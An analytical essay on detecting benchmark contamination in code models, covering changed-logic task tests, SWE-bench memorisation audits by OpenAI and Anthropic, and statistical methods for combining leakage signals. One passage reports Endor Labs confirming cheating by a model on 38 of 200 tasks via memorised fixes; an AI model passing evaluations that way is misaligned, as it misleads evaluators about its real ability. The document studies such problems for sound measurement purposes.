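The index combines two averages, so a high value does not guarantee that the failed answers are the ones that resemble the old solutions. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original tasks and loses 40 of them when the logic changes. If its answers to the 40 lost tasks have a similarity of 0.8 and its other answers 0.2, the average is 0.44 and the HMI is 0.22. If the lost tasks have a similarity of 0.2 and the others 0.6, the average and the HMI are the same, although the failed answers now bear little resemblance to the old solutions.

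Scoring each item separately removes this ambiguity. For each task, the evaluator records the similarity of the answer if the model solved the original task but failed the changed one, and 0 otherwise, then averages over all the tasks. In the example, this average is 0.32 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

Similarity is hard to interpret even for a single answer. The published solution for finding the k largest numbers calls `nlargest`, and the changed task needs only `nsmallest` in its place, so a model that solves the changed task correctly will write something very close to the published solution. The convincing cases are failures in which the model gives the old answer. Another task is to compute the nth decagonal number, which is 27 for n = 3, and the changed version is to compute the nth dodecagonal number, which is 33. A model that returns 27 has probably used the old formula,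 though it may have confused the two words.

### Wording, difficulty and tests

Chen and colleagues checked whether the changed tasks were harder or worse written than the originals. On MBPP+, an extended version of the MBPP exercises, human reviewers judged 91% of the changed tasks about as difficult as the originals, 5% easier and 4% harder. On BigCodeBench, they judged 79% about equal, 10% easier and 11% harder. Neither set shows a general shift towards harder tasks.

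To test the effect of wording, the researchers had the same language model rephrase the original descriptions without changing the tasks. For Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, the average relative drop on MBPP+ was 0.000 after rephrasing and 0.118 after a change of logic. On BigCodeBench, the drops were 0.054 and 0.459. Awkward phrasing therefore explains little of the drop after a change of logic.

The rephrased tasks kept their original tests, however, so this control cannot reveal problems with the tests for the changed tasks. On MBPP+, Chen and colleagues reused the official test inputs and computed new outputs from the changed solutions. On BigCodeBench, they had to create new tests. If a new test required a detail missing from the task description, it would lower a model's score regardless of what the model remembered. This may partly explain why the drop was so much larger on BigCodeBench.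 A second, independent set of tests for the same changed tasks would help determine whether it does.

### Model size and further training

The table gives BigCodeBench results for Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of different sizes, with the HMI of the matching Coder models, which had extra training on code. The smallest Instruct model is missing because it solved fewer than 10% of the original tasks, too few for a stable relative drop.

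| Parameters | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Relative drop | HMI | HMI of Coder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 9.6% | 0.58 | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| 3 billion | 31.3% | 16.5% | 0.47 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| 7 billion | 38.0% | 19.7% | 0.48 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 14 billion | 39.0% | 24.6% | 0.37 | 0.084 | 0.124 |
| 32 billion | 44.0% | 27.0% | 0.39 | 0.114 | 0.118 |

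Larger models generally had a lower HMI, but the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model had a higher one than the 14-billion-parameter model. Dividing each HMI by the relative drop gives an average similarity of about 0.23 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Their drops were nearly equal, so the difference in HMI comes mostly from similarity. Similarity did not decline steadily with size, so the lower HMI of larger models mostly reflects their greater success on changed tasks, and they may have memorised just as much as smaller models.

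The kind of change also mattered. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter Instruct model's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 48.8% when a constraint changed, such as the limits of a loop. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 80.9% when the logic was reversed, for example by asking for a minimum instead of a maximum. A model that recited old solutions should have failed the reversed tasks too.

Chen and colleagues then compared two kinds of further training. They trained models on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the remaining fifth, in both original and changed form. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the published solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when they passed all the tests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the percentages of tasks solved converted into counts out of 228.

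| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Relative drop | Similarity | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.373 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| Supervised | 63 | 35 | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement | 61 | 39 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

Supervised training more than doubled the HMI, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. The same was true for Qwen models. But the number of solved tasks differs by only a few within each column, so nearly all of the increase comes from similarity. A model trained on the published solutions learns their coding style, so its answers to other tasks will look more like the published ones whether or not it solves them.

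### Why a high index does not show membership

The supervised model's HMI rose sharply, although the model had never trained on the 228 test tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the increase does not show memorisation of those tasks and their solutions. The model may have come to rely on solution patterns from other tasks, or have become worse at adapting to a changed description. Chen and colleagues say that HMI measures behaviour and is not direct evidence of memorised training data.

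An earlier version of their paper made a stronger claim, introducing a "memorization score" meant to quantify memorisation. The score averaged the accuracy drops from three separate changes to each task (scrambling its text, paraphrasing it and changing its logic). It then added the amount by which answers to the logic-changed tasks resembled the old solutions more than the new ones. That comparison dealt with the `nlargest` problem, because a correct answer to the new task should be closer to the new solution. The current index omits the comparison.

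The earlier version also contains an experiment with a known leak. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 226 MBPP+ tasks and tested it on the same tasks. The last two columns of the table compare the model's answers on the logic-changed tasks with the old and new solutions.

| Passes over the tasks | Original solved | Paraphrased solved | Changed logic solved | Similarity to old solutions | Similarity to new solutions |
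|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 62.8% | 44.2% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| 20 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 42.9% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| 60 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 42.9% | 0.612 | 0.279 |

After 60 passes, the model solved nearly all the tasks it had trained on, and paraphrasing them made almost no difference. Its accuracy on the logic-changed tasks was no better than before training, and its answers to them had become much more similar to the old solutions. A change of logic can therefore expose a heavy leak that a paraphrase misses. Ten passes were enough to reverse the order of the two similarities, but even that is far more exposure than most benchmark items get in ordinary training. The experiment does not show whether one or two copies would have a detectable effect.

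### What each comparison can attribute to leakage

Comparing models, as with GSM1k, can show that the new questions are not simply harder for all of them, for example if GPT-4o does equally well on both sets and Yi-6B-Chat loses 8 points. But the models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could affect both a model's familiarity with the original questions and its drop in score. The comparison can suggest that leakage is common among a group of models, but it is weak evidence of leakage in any one of them.

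Comparing bugs within one model, as in the program-repair study, removes the differences between models but introduces differences between bugs, which vary in difficulty, style and source project. Comparing a task with a changed version of itself removes most of these too, because the two versions share their subject and nearly all their wording. This comparison still doesn't show where the model learned the solution it reuses. The solution could come from the benchmark, from ordinary code that solves the same problem, or from a general pattern that the model applies to many tasks.

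Answering that question requires a version of the model that has not seen the code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares a version of Olmo-3-32B from before it trained on certain code with one from after. Both versions were given the opening lines of Python functions to complete. Because two programs can do the same thing with different text, the researchers measured whether the completions worked like the training code as well as whether they looked like it. They found clear evidence that the later version had memorised what some of the code did, beyond what comparing the text revealed.

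This design comes closer to the missing counterfactual than a correlation between models or a change of logic can. However, the later version had also trained on much other material, and related code might have taught it the same functions.

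## How AI developers check their own benchmark scores for memorisation

Developers have their models' training data, token probabilities and earlier versions, which outside researchers lack, so they could run nearly every test described so far on their own models. What they publish is much narrower and appears mostly in system cards, the documents in which they report a new model's test results. In 2026, much of the discussion concerned one family of benchmarks.

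SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix, then asks for a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes tests the model cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

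In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had memorised some of the tasks, and many of the tests were faulty.

The first sign of memorisation was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, which involves the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

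OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and reference patch (the fix that the project's programmers wrote), and could change its approach over 15 turns. One model judged how much each answer revealed about the task. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. All three models questioned reproduced exact details of some descriptions or fixes.

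Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only the ID of a Django task, yet it described the right bug and gave the corrected line. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another task's description and wrote the new condition exactly as in the reference patch, but it may have learned that condition from later versions of Django, which contain the fix, rather than from the benchmark. Claude quoted four lines of code and the comment above them, but the reference patch deletes those lines, so a model attempting the task would find them in the code it received. This is evidence that Claude memorised source code, but not that it memorised the solution.

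OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. The examples show that memorisation occurred, but they do not measure its effect on scores.

The finding about faulty tests came from a separate audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers fixed at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

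OpenAI audited tasks on which a model had struggled, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. But these faults make memorisation more useful. A model that works only from the description will often fail such a test, while one that has memorised the project's real fix can supply the name or extra behaviour it requires.

### Anthropic's screening of its patches

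Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported large gains on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and Pro has harder tasks that require larger code changes. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so few outsiders could repeat the tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks screened | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
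|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

Anthropic found some signs of memorisation in all three. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the reference patch.

To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution came from memory. This model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or a distinctive comment copied word for word. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged patches that shared long stretches of comment text with the reference.

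Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. If any attempt looked memorised, the task counted as suspect for all three models. Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks and recalculated the pass rates, repeating this for thresholds from 0 to 1.

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, although the results became unstable once fewer than about 30 tasks remained. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

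As Anthropic put suspect tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while those of the older models fell. In the caption to the results, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some harder tasks that the older models couldn't solve. Another possibility is that it solved these tasks without memorisation and the auditor mistook its correct patches for memorised ones.

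The 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found faulty offer a separate check. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it failed about 30 tasks in an average run. Even if all 30 were faulty, it passed at least about 52 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. It may have remembered what the tests required, but it may also have guessed a natural name such as `get_annotation` or written a more thorough fix than the description asked for. Some of the faults may also be less serious than OpenAI thought. Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by reporting how often its auditor flagged those 82 tasks, although the auditor might miss a model that remembers one parameter name, as GPT-5.2 did, and writes the rest of the patch itself.

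### An objection to the filter

*anthropic-error*, by the GitHub user kmdupr33, simulates a case in which every improvement comes from memorisation, yet the newer model stays ahead after filtering. If that can happen, a lead that remains after filtering does not show that the improvement is genuine.

The simulation has 500 tasks. The older model has an 80% chance of solving each task and receives a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9 for each, whether or not it solved the task. The newer model has the same results and scores, except that each task the older model failed has a 50% chance of becoming a success from memory. When that happens, the task's memorisation score rises by between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. The newer model therefore solves about 90% of the tasks, and its entire 10-point lead is due to memorisation.

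However, Anthropic removes a suspect task for every model, while the simulation removes tasks from each model separately, according to that model's own scores. When the newer model has memorised a task, the simulation drops it from that model's results but often keeps it in the older model's results as a failure. The newer model keeps most of its lead because the two models are no longer scored on the same tasks.

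The table gives the expected lead under each filter, using the simulation's own assumptions.

| Threshold | Lead with separate filters | Lead with Anthropic's joint filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no tasks removed) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 8.9 | 0.0 |

The joint filter cuts the false lead by more than half at a threshold of 0.7 and eliminates it at 0.15. The simulation therefore does not refute Anthropic's analysis. It suggests that a joint filter can expose memorisation, as long as the auditor gives memorised solutions higher scores.

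The objection still holds if the newer model's memorisation scores do not rise when it solves a task from memory, perhaps because it rewrites the remembered fix in its own style. The filter then removes memorised and genuine successes at the same rate, and the 10-point lead remains at every threshold. A lead that remains after filtering can therefore come from real ability or from memorisation that the auditor missed.

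If memorisation explained Mythos Preview's whole 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, a rough calculation suggests that the auditor missed about two-thirds of the tasks the model solved from memory. The lead amounts to about 66 of the 500 tasks. If the filter removed 50 tasks at the 0.7 threshold, the lead of at least 9.6 points on the remaining 450 amounts to at least 43 tasks. The same calculation for SWE-bench Pro gives more than three-quarters. Both estimates assume that the removed tasks Mythos Preview had not solved from memory did not favour either model.

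Memorisation could therefore explain part of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless the auditor was poor at detecting it. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and does not report how many memorised solutions they miss. The company could measure this by training a copy of the model on some of the reference patches and counting how many of that copy's solutions the auditor flags.

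Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview improved by similar amounts on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. These serve as a parallel benchmark, and the similar gains would be strong evidence if the internal tasks were comparable to the public ones. But Anthropic does not name these benchmarks or give their scores in its discussion of contamination, so readers cannot compare the public and private gains.

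The system card reports one large gain on new material. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Leakage is unlikely to explain that gain, but the Olympiad tests mathematical proofs, so the result does not show how much of the SWE-bench improvement is genuine.

### Rewritten charts and withheld tools

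Anthropic's auditor serves as a familiarity signal, but it measures how much the patch the model wrote overlaps with the reference patch, not the likelihood the model assigns to the reference. This makes it closer to n-gram completion or to the similarity score that Chen and colleagues used. A model can assign a high probability to the reference patch and still submit something else. Its patch can also match the reference because there is only one sensible way to fix the bug.

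Overlap is measured only on the fix, whereas the program-repair study calculated NLL over the whole file. Anthropic could also have measured the likelihood of the fix alone, since it has access to its own models' token probabilities.

The SWE-bench analysis has no transformation test. Anthropic removed suspect tasks but did not alter any, so the analysis gives no evidence of whether Mythos Preview would still solve them in a different form. Anthropic could have renamed functions throughout a project, for example, much as De Koning and colleagues did renaming within single functions.

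Anthropic did run such a test for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its filters had removed training examples with images that matched the benchmark's. But when Anthropic searched the pre-training data for distinctive answers, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs there as text, which is direct evidence of membership.

Anthropic then rewrote 100 items by hand to change the correct answer. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributes little to its model's CharXiv score.

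This is the best-designed of the checks, but it could miss moderate inflation. All three models improved, so the new items may be slightly easier, and there is no clean model to show how much scores should have risen. The sample is also small. For a model that scores about 86% on 100 items, chance variation between questions produces a standard error of 3.5 points, so a few points of inflation could go unnoticed. Anthropic also doesn't report whether results on the items it found in the training data differed from results on the rest, which would have combined the two kinds of evidence for each item.

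Anthropic left out a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro. It had found that many of the benchmark's images entered the training data through textbooks and homework-help sites. Only the few questions about charts and figures were easy to rewrite at the same difficulty, and Anthropic judged that testing those alone would give a biased picture.

Anthropic used a different method for BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Without tools or its usual extended reasoning, it should have been able to answer few questions, but it still got 24.0% right. It worked towards the solution by deduction in some long answers, so Anthropic also looked only at answers of up to 5,000 tokens, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic regards this as a better upper limit on memorisation. Memorisation may have raised the 86.9% score by well under 15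 points, because some of the correct short answers may come from general knowledge and the model could have found others by searching. But the limit is not strict, because a model may recall more when it has time to reason.

### What later reports contain

Developers did not settle on a standard procedure after April. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, still reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 95% and 95.5%. For memorisation screening, it refers readers to the April card for Mythos Preview, which explains the method but gives results only for older models, so it cannot show how much the new one had memorised. The April card had also described SWE-bench Pro as having no public leakage of solutions, despite reporting signs of memorisation there. The June card corrects this and says only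 that leakage is reduced.

An outside test of Fable 5 suggests that new screening would have been worthwhile. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran the model on its own benchmark of 200 tasks and confirmed cheating on 38. It attributes almost all of these cases to fixes the model had memorised from training data, and points out that no instruction in a prompt can prevent this. The benchmark differs from SWE-bench, so the 19% rate does not apply there, but memorised fixes were evidently still affecting the model's answers.

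OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February because, using its questioning method, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and noted that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI found about 30% of the tasks to be broken and named no replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June.

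By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer reported SWE-bench Verified. It still reported SWE-bench Pro, but did not mention memorisation screening alongside the scores. It also added DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. However, Anthropic found that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests were faulty, rejecting valid solutions because they had been written with one particular solution in mind.

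OpenAI also moved towards newer material. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists no SWE-bench scores among the model's coding results. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older vulnerabilities in this benchmark, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

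The drops of 61 and 73 points are far larger than those on GSM1k, but leakage may not be the main cause, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. Results from a model known not to have seen the old flaws would separate difficulty from exposure, but OpenAI reports none. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the old flaws to 33.5 on the new ones, so exposure to the old flaws is unlikely to explain that lead.

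Readers can attempt a similar comparison between SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, using the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Fable 5.1 is almost 17 points ahead of Sol on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and about 5 points behind it on the newer one, DeepSWE. Greater exposure to SWE-bench Pro could explain this reversal, but so could differences in the kind of task or in how each developer ran the tests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 failed some DeepSWE tasks because it did more than the hidden tests allowed. Three models are too few to use a method such as ConStat.

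## How to weigh the two signals together

A low NLL on a benchmark and a drop in scores when its items are altered are both evidence of leakage. How much stronger they are together than alone depends mainly on whether both results could be misleading for the same reason.

### Why the causes of error matter

Psychologists met this problem when measuring personality. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish reliability, which is agreement between nearly identical tests, from validity, which is agreement between very different methods. The first shows that a measurement is repeatable, while the second is some evidence that both methods measure the intended trait. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree.

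One of their examples shows how agreement within a single method can mislead. Schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the rating and test score for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected the children's general opinion of each other more than four separate traits.

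Campbell and Fiske also want evidence that a measure does not track things it is not meant to measure. An evaluator could check whether NLL predicts the performance drop better than it predicts a function's length or how often other models repair the function. If NLL predicts length just as well, its agreement with the drop is weak evidence of leakage.

Epidemiologists call a similar approach triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not qualify, because the methods share measurement errors and missing variables. By that reasoning, perplexity, Min-K% and the zlib ratio, computed for one model on one benchmark, are closer to one line of evidence than to three.

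Methods that look different can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues discuss testing whether a form of cholesterol causes heart disease with a trial of statins and with a study comparing people who have different variants of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. If blocking that enzyme affects the heart in some way other than through cholesterol, both studies will give the same wrong answer. A study of variants in genes unrelated to the enzyme would complement the trial better.

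Triangulation works best when the methods' likely biases push results in opposite directions. Rewriting code usually makes it less conventional, so a model's success may drop because of style alone. An evaluator could add a test that starts with unconventional code and makes it more conventional. If style caused the first drop, success should rise on this test, but a model that relied on the memorised wording should do worse. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches like these before a study begins.

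### An exception to the rule

Varied evidence is not always stronger than repeated evidence from one source. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two instruments. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. In one case, the hypothesis starts at 50%, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two reports from one instrument raise the hypothesis to 80%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. An instrument that answers at random would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so getting two is a reason to trust it.

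This exception depends on the errors being random. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assume instead that an unreliable instrument is biased and always gives the same answer. With the same numbers, their formulas give 65% for one instrument and 77% for two, and they prove that instruments with independent reliability always do better in this comparison. Their assumption is closer to the leakage problem, because a low NLL caused by conventional style will recur every time the evaluator measures it.

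But Claveau and Grenier also find that checking two different consequences of a hypothesis can be worse than checking one of them twice, and they call the preference for variety at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". NLL and transformation tests check different consequences of leakage, and either consequence may fail to appear after a real leak. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models simplify by treating an unreliable instrument as completely uninformative. NLL can be biased and still carry some information.

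Partial independence is common in science. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives the example of OPERA and ICARUS, two experiments that studied the same beam of neutrinos with separate detectors. A fault in one detector would not affect the other, but a fault in the beam would affect both. Likewise, NLL and the performance drop are separate measurements of the same model on the same items, so anything unusual about those items can affect both.

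### A worked example

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a result supports leakage:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the item leaked / probability of the result if it did not

The odds of leakage after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item is as likely to have leaked as not. Low NLL occurs in 60% of leaked items and 30% of clean ones, and a performance drop occurs in 70% of leaked items and 35% of clean ones. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so either one alone raises the odds of leakage from 1:1 to 2:1.

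If the signals are independent among leaked items and among clean items, both occur in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of leaked items and 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of clean ones. The odds that an item with both signals is leaked are then 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

Now suppose the signals share a cause, such as popular, idiomatic code, which can both lower NLL and make a model more sensitive to rewriting. Among items with low NLL, suppose the drop occurs in 75% of leaked items and 60% of clean ones. Both signals then occur in 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of all leaked items and 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of all clean ones, so the odds are 2.5 to 1. Once the evaluator knows that NLL is low, the drop multiplies the odds by 1.25 instead of 2.

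The table shows how many items would give each result out of 1,000 leaked and 1,000 clean ones.

| Result | Independent: leaked / clean | Likelihood ratio | Shared cause: leaked / clean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 420 / 105 | 4.0 | 450 / 180 | 2.5 |
| Low NLL only | 180 / 195 | 0.92 | 150 / 120 | 1.25 |
| Drop only | 280 / 245 | 1.14 | 250 / 170 | 1.47 |
| Neither | 120 / 455 | 0.26 | 150 / 530 | 0.28 |

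Low NLL is equally common in the two scenarios, and so is the drop. An evaluator who validates each signal separately therefore cannot tell which scenario applies. Telling the scenarios apart requires counting how often the two signals occur together, especially on clean items.

It is not a problem if the two signals coincide on leaked items, since memorisation should produce both. If 90% of leaked items with low NLL also showed the drop, but still only 35% of clean items with low NLL did, the odds of leakage would be about 5 to 1, higher than if the signals were independent.

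Length, like idiomatic code, is a plausible shared cause of both signals. A model has more context for the later parts of a long file, which tends to lower the average NLL, and a long function offers more places to edit. De Koning and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits partly reflects a bug's size, since a function with three local variables undergoes three renamings. The source project can also affect both signals.

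The model's ability is a less obvious shared cause. Braun warns that a detector applied to text containing the correct answer may respond to whether the model can solve the item. Leakage raises that ability, so the detector may only measure the higher score again rather than provide separate evidence of what caused it. Braun therefore applies the detector only to the part of the item before the answer, and an evaluator can compute NLL on the same part.

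The result also depends on the starting probability that an item leaked. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data and found, on average, 2.8% of the items in Java benchmarks, and only 2 of 483 bugs from Defects4J. Their search may have missed copies inside longer files. But if 2.8% were the right starting probability, an item with both signals would have only a 10% chance of having leaked if the signals were independent, and 7% with the shared cause.

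### Requiring both signals or either one

An evaluator who wants to flag individual items has to choose a rule. These are the error rates in the worked example.

| Rule | Leaked items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low NLL | 60% | 30% |
| Drop | 70% | 35% |
| Both, if independent | 42% | 10.5% |
| Both, with a shared cause | 45% | 18% |
| Either, if independent | 88% | 54.5% |
| Either, with a shared cause | 85% | 47% |

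Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses more than half of the leaked items. With the shared cause, it misses nearly as many leaked items as it would if the signals were independent, but it reduces false alarms less.

Whether to require one signal or both depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. An evaluator removing suspect items from a large benchmark may accept either signal, because losing some clean items does little harm. Before accusing a developer of training on the test, an evaluator should require both signals and then look for further evidence.

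### Combining p-values

Likelihood ratios require some knowledge of how leaked items behave. A p-value requires only a comparison with clean items, so an evaluator may prefer to compute one for each signal and combine them. The best-known way is Fisher's method, which for two p-values uses

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

Fisher's method combines the two tests' p-values, p₁ and p₂, into the statistic X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂). If neither signal is present and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, X is 13.45 and the combined p-value is 0.009.

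When the tests are dependent, small p-values coincide by chance more often than Fisher's method assumes. In the extreme case where both tests always give the same p-value, the method gives false alarms 9.3% of the time when the evaluator intended 5%, and 3.6% when the evaluator intended 1%. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that a method that assumes independence is also testing that assumption, together with the hypothesis. A small combined p-value could result solely from the assumption being wrong.

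The table applies Fisher's method and several alternatives to p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

| Method | Combined p-value | Valid when |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.009 | The tests are independent |
| Cauchy combination | 0.034 | The tests are independent or always agree, and approximately in some other cases |
| Larger p-value | 0.04 | Always, for the claim that both signals are present |
| Twice the smaller p-value (Bonferroni) | 0.06 | Always, for the claim that at least one signal is present |
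| Twice the average | 0.07 | Always, for the claim that at least one signal is present |

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows that doubling the average of the p-values gives a valid p-value under any form of dependence. With two tests, however, doubling the smaller p-value is at least as good, because the smaller value never exceeds the average.

The Cauchy combination converts each p-value into a value from a Cauchy distribution, averages these values and converts the average back into a p-value. According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), this works because the average has the same distribution whether the Cauchy values are independent or identical. The method is less reliable under other kinds of dependence, and *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) cites simulations in which it seemed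 to give too many false alarms.

Most of these methods test whether at least one signal is present, but most evaluators want to make a stronger claim. For example, Fisher's method combines p-values of 0.0001 and 0.9 into 0.0009, even though the second test found no sign of its signal. To claim that both signals are present, the evaluator should report the larger p-value. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (2025) gives the general formula, which reduces to the larger p-value for two tests and is valid under any dependence between them.

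An evaluator with enough clean controls can also keep Fisher's statistic but replace its assumed distribution. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) describes such an adjustment, which has no simple formula. For leakage, the evaluator could compute X in a permutation test like the one Shihab and colleagues used, keeping each item's NLL and drop together when shuffling the labels. This preserves the dependence between the two measurements and needs no further queries to the model. Bugs from the same project should keep the same label because they are not independent.

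None of these methods accounts for a shared cause such as idiomatic code. If the benchmark contains more idiomatic code than the controls, its NLL will be lower and its drop under transformation will be larger. Both p-values will then be small because the differences are real, even if leakage didn't cause them.

### A model of individual items

A regression on individual items can test whether rewriting does more harm to familiar items while adjusting for some of the shared causes. It predicts the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model solves an item:

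log-odds of success = a + b₁T + b₂F + b₃(T × F) + adjustments

T is 0 for the original item and 1 for the altered one. F is the item's familiarity, such as its NLL percentile, reversed so that higher values mean more familiar text and centered so that the average is zero. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of altering an item of average familiarity, and b₂ is the advantage familiar items have in their original form. The interaction, b₃, is negative if altering items does more harm to familiar ones.

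The regression should adjust for difficulty, length and the number of edits, and include separate interactions of T with difficulty and with length. Without its interaction, the length term accounts for long functions being harder to repair in both versions, but not for rewriting affecting them more. Difficulty estimates should come from people or other models, because leakage may already have raised the suspect model's success on the originals. The regression should also give each item its own baseline and allow for similarities within a project, so that it does not count ten attempts at one bug as ten separate bugs.

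A clean benchmark provides a further contrast. This table uses invented success rates.

| Items | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect benchmark, familiar | 60% | 45% | 15 |
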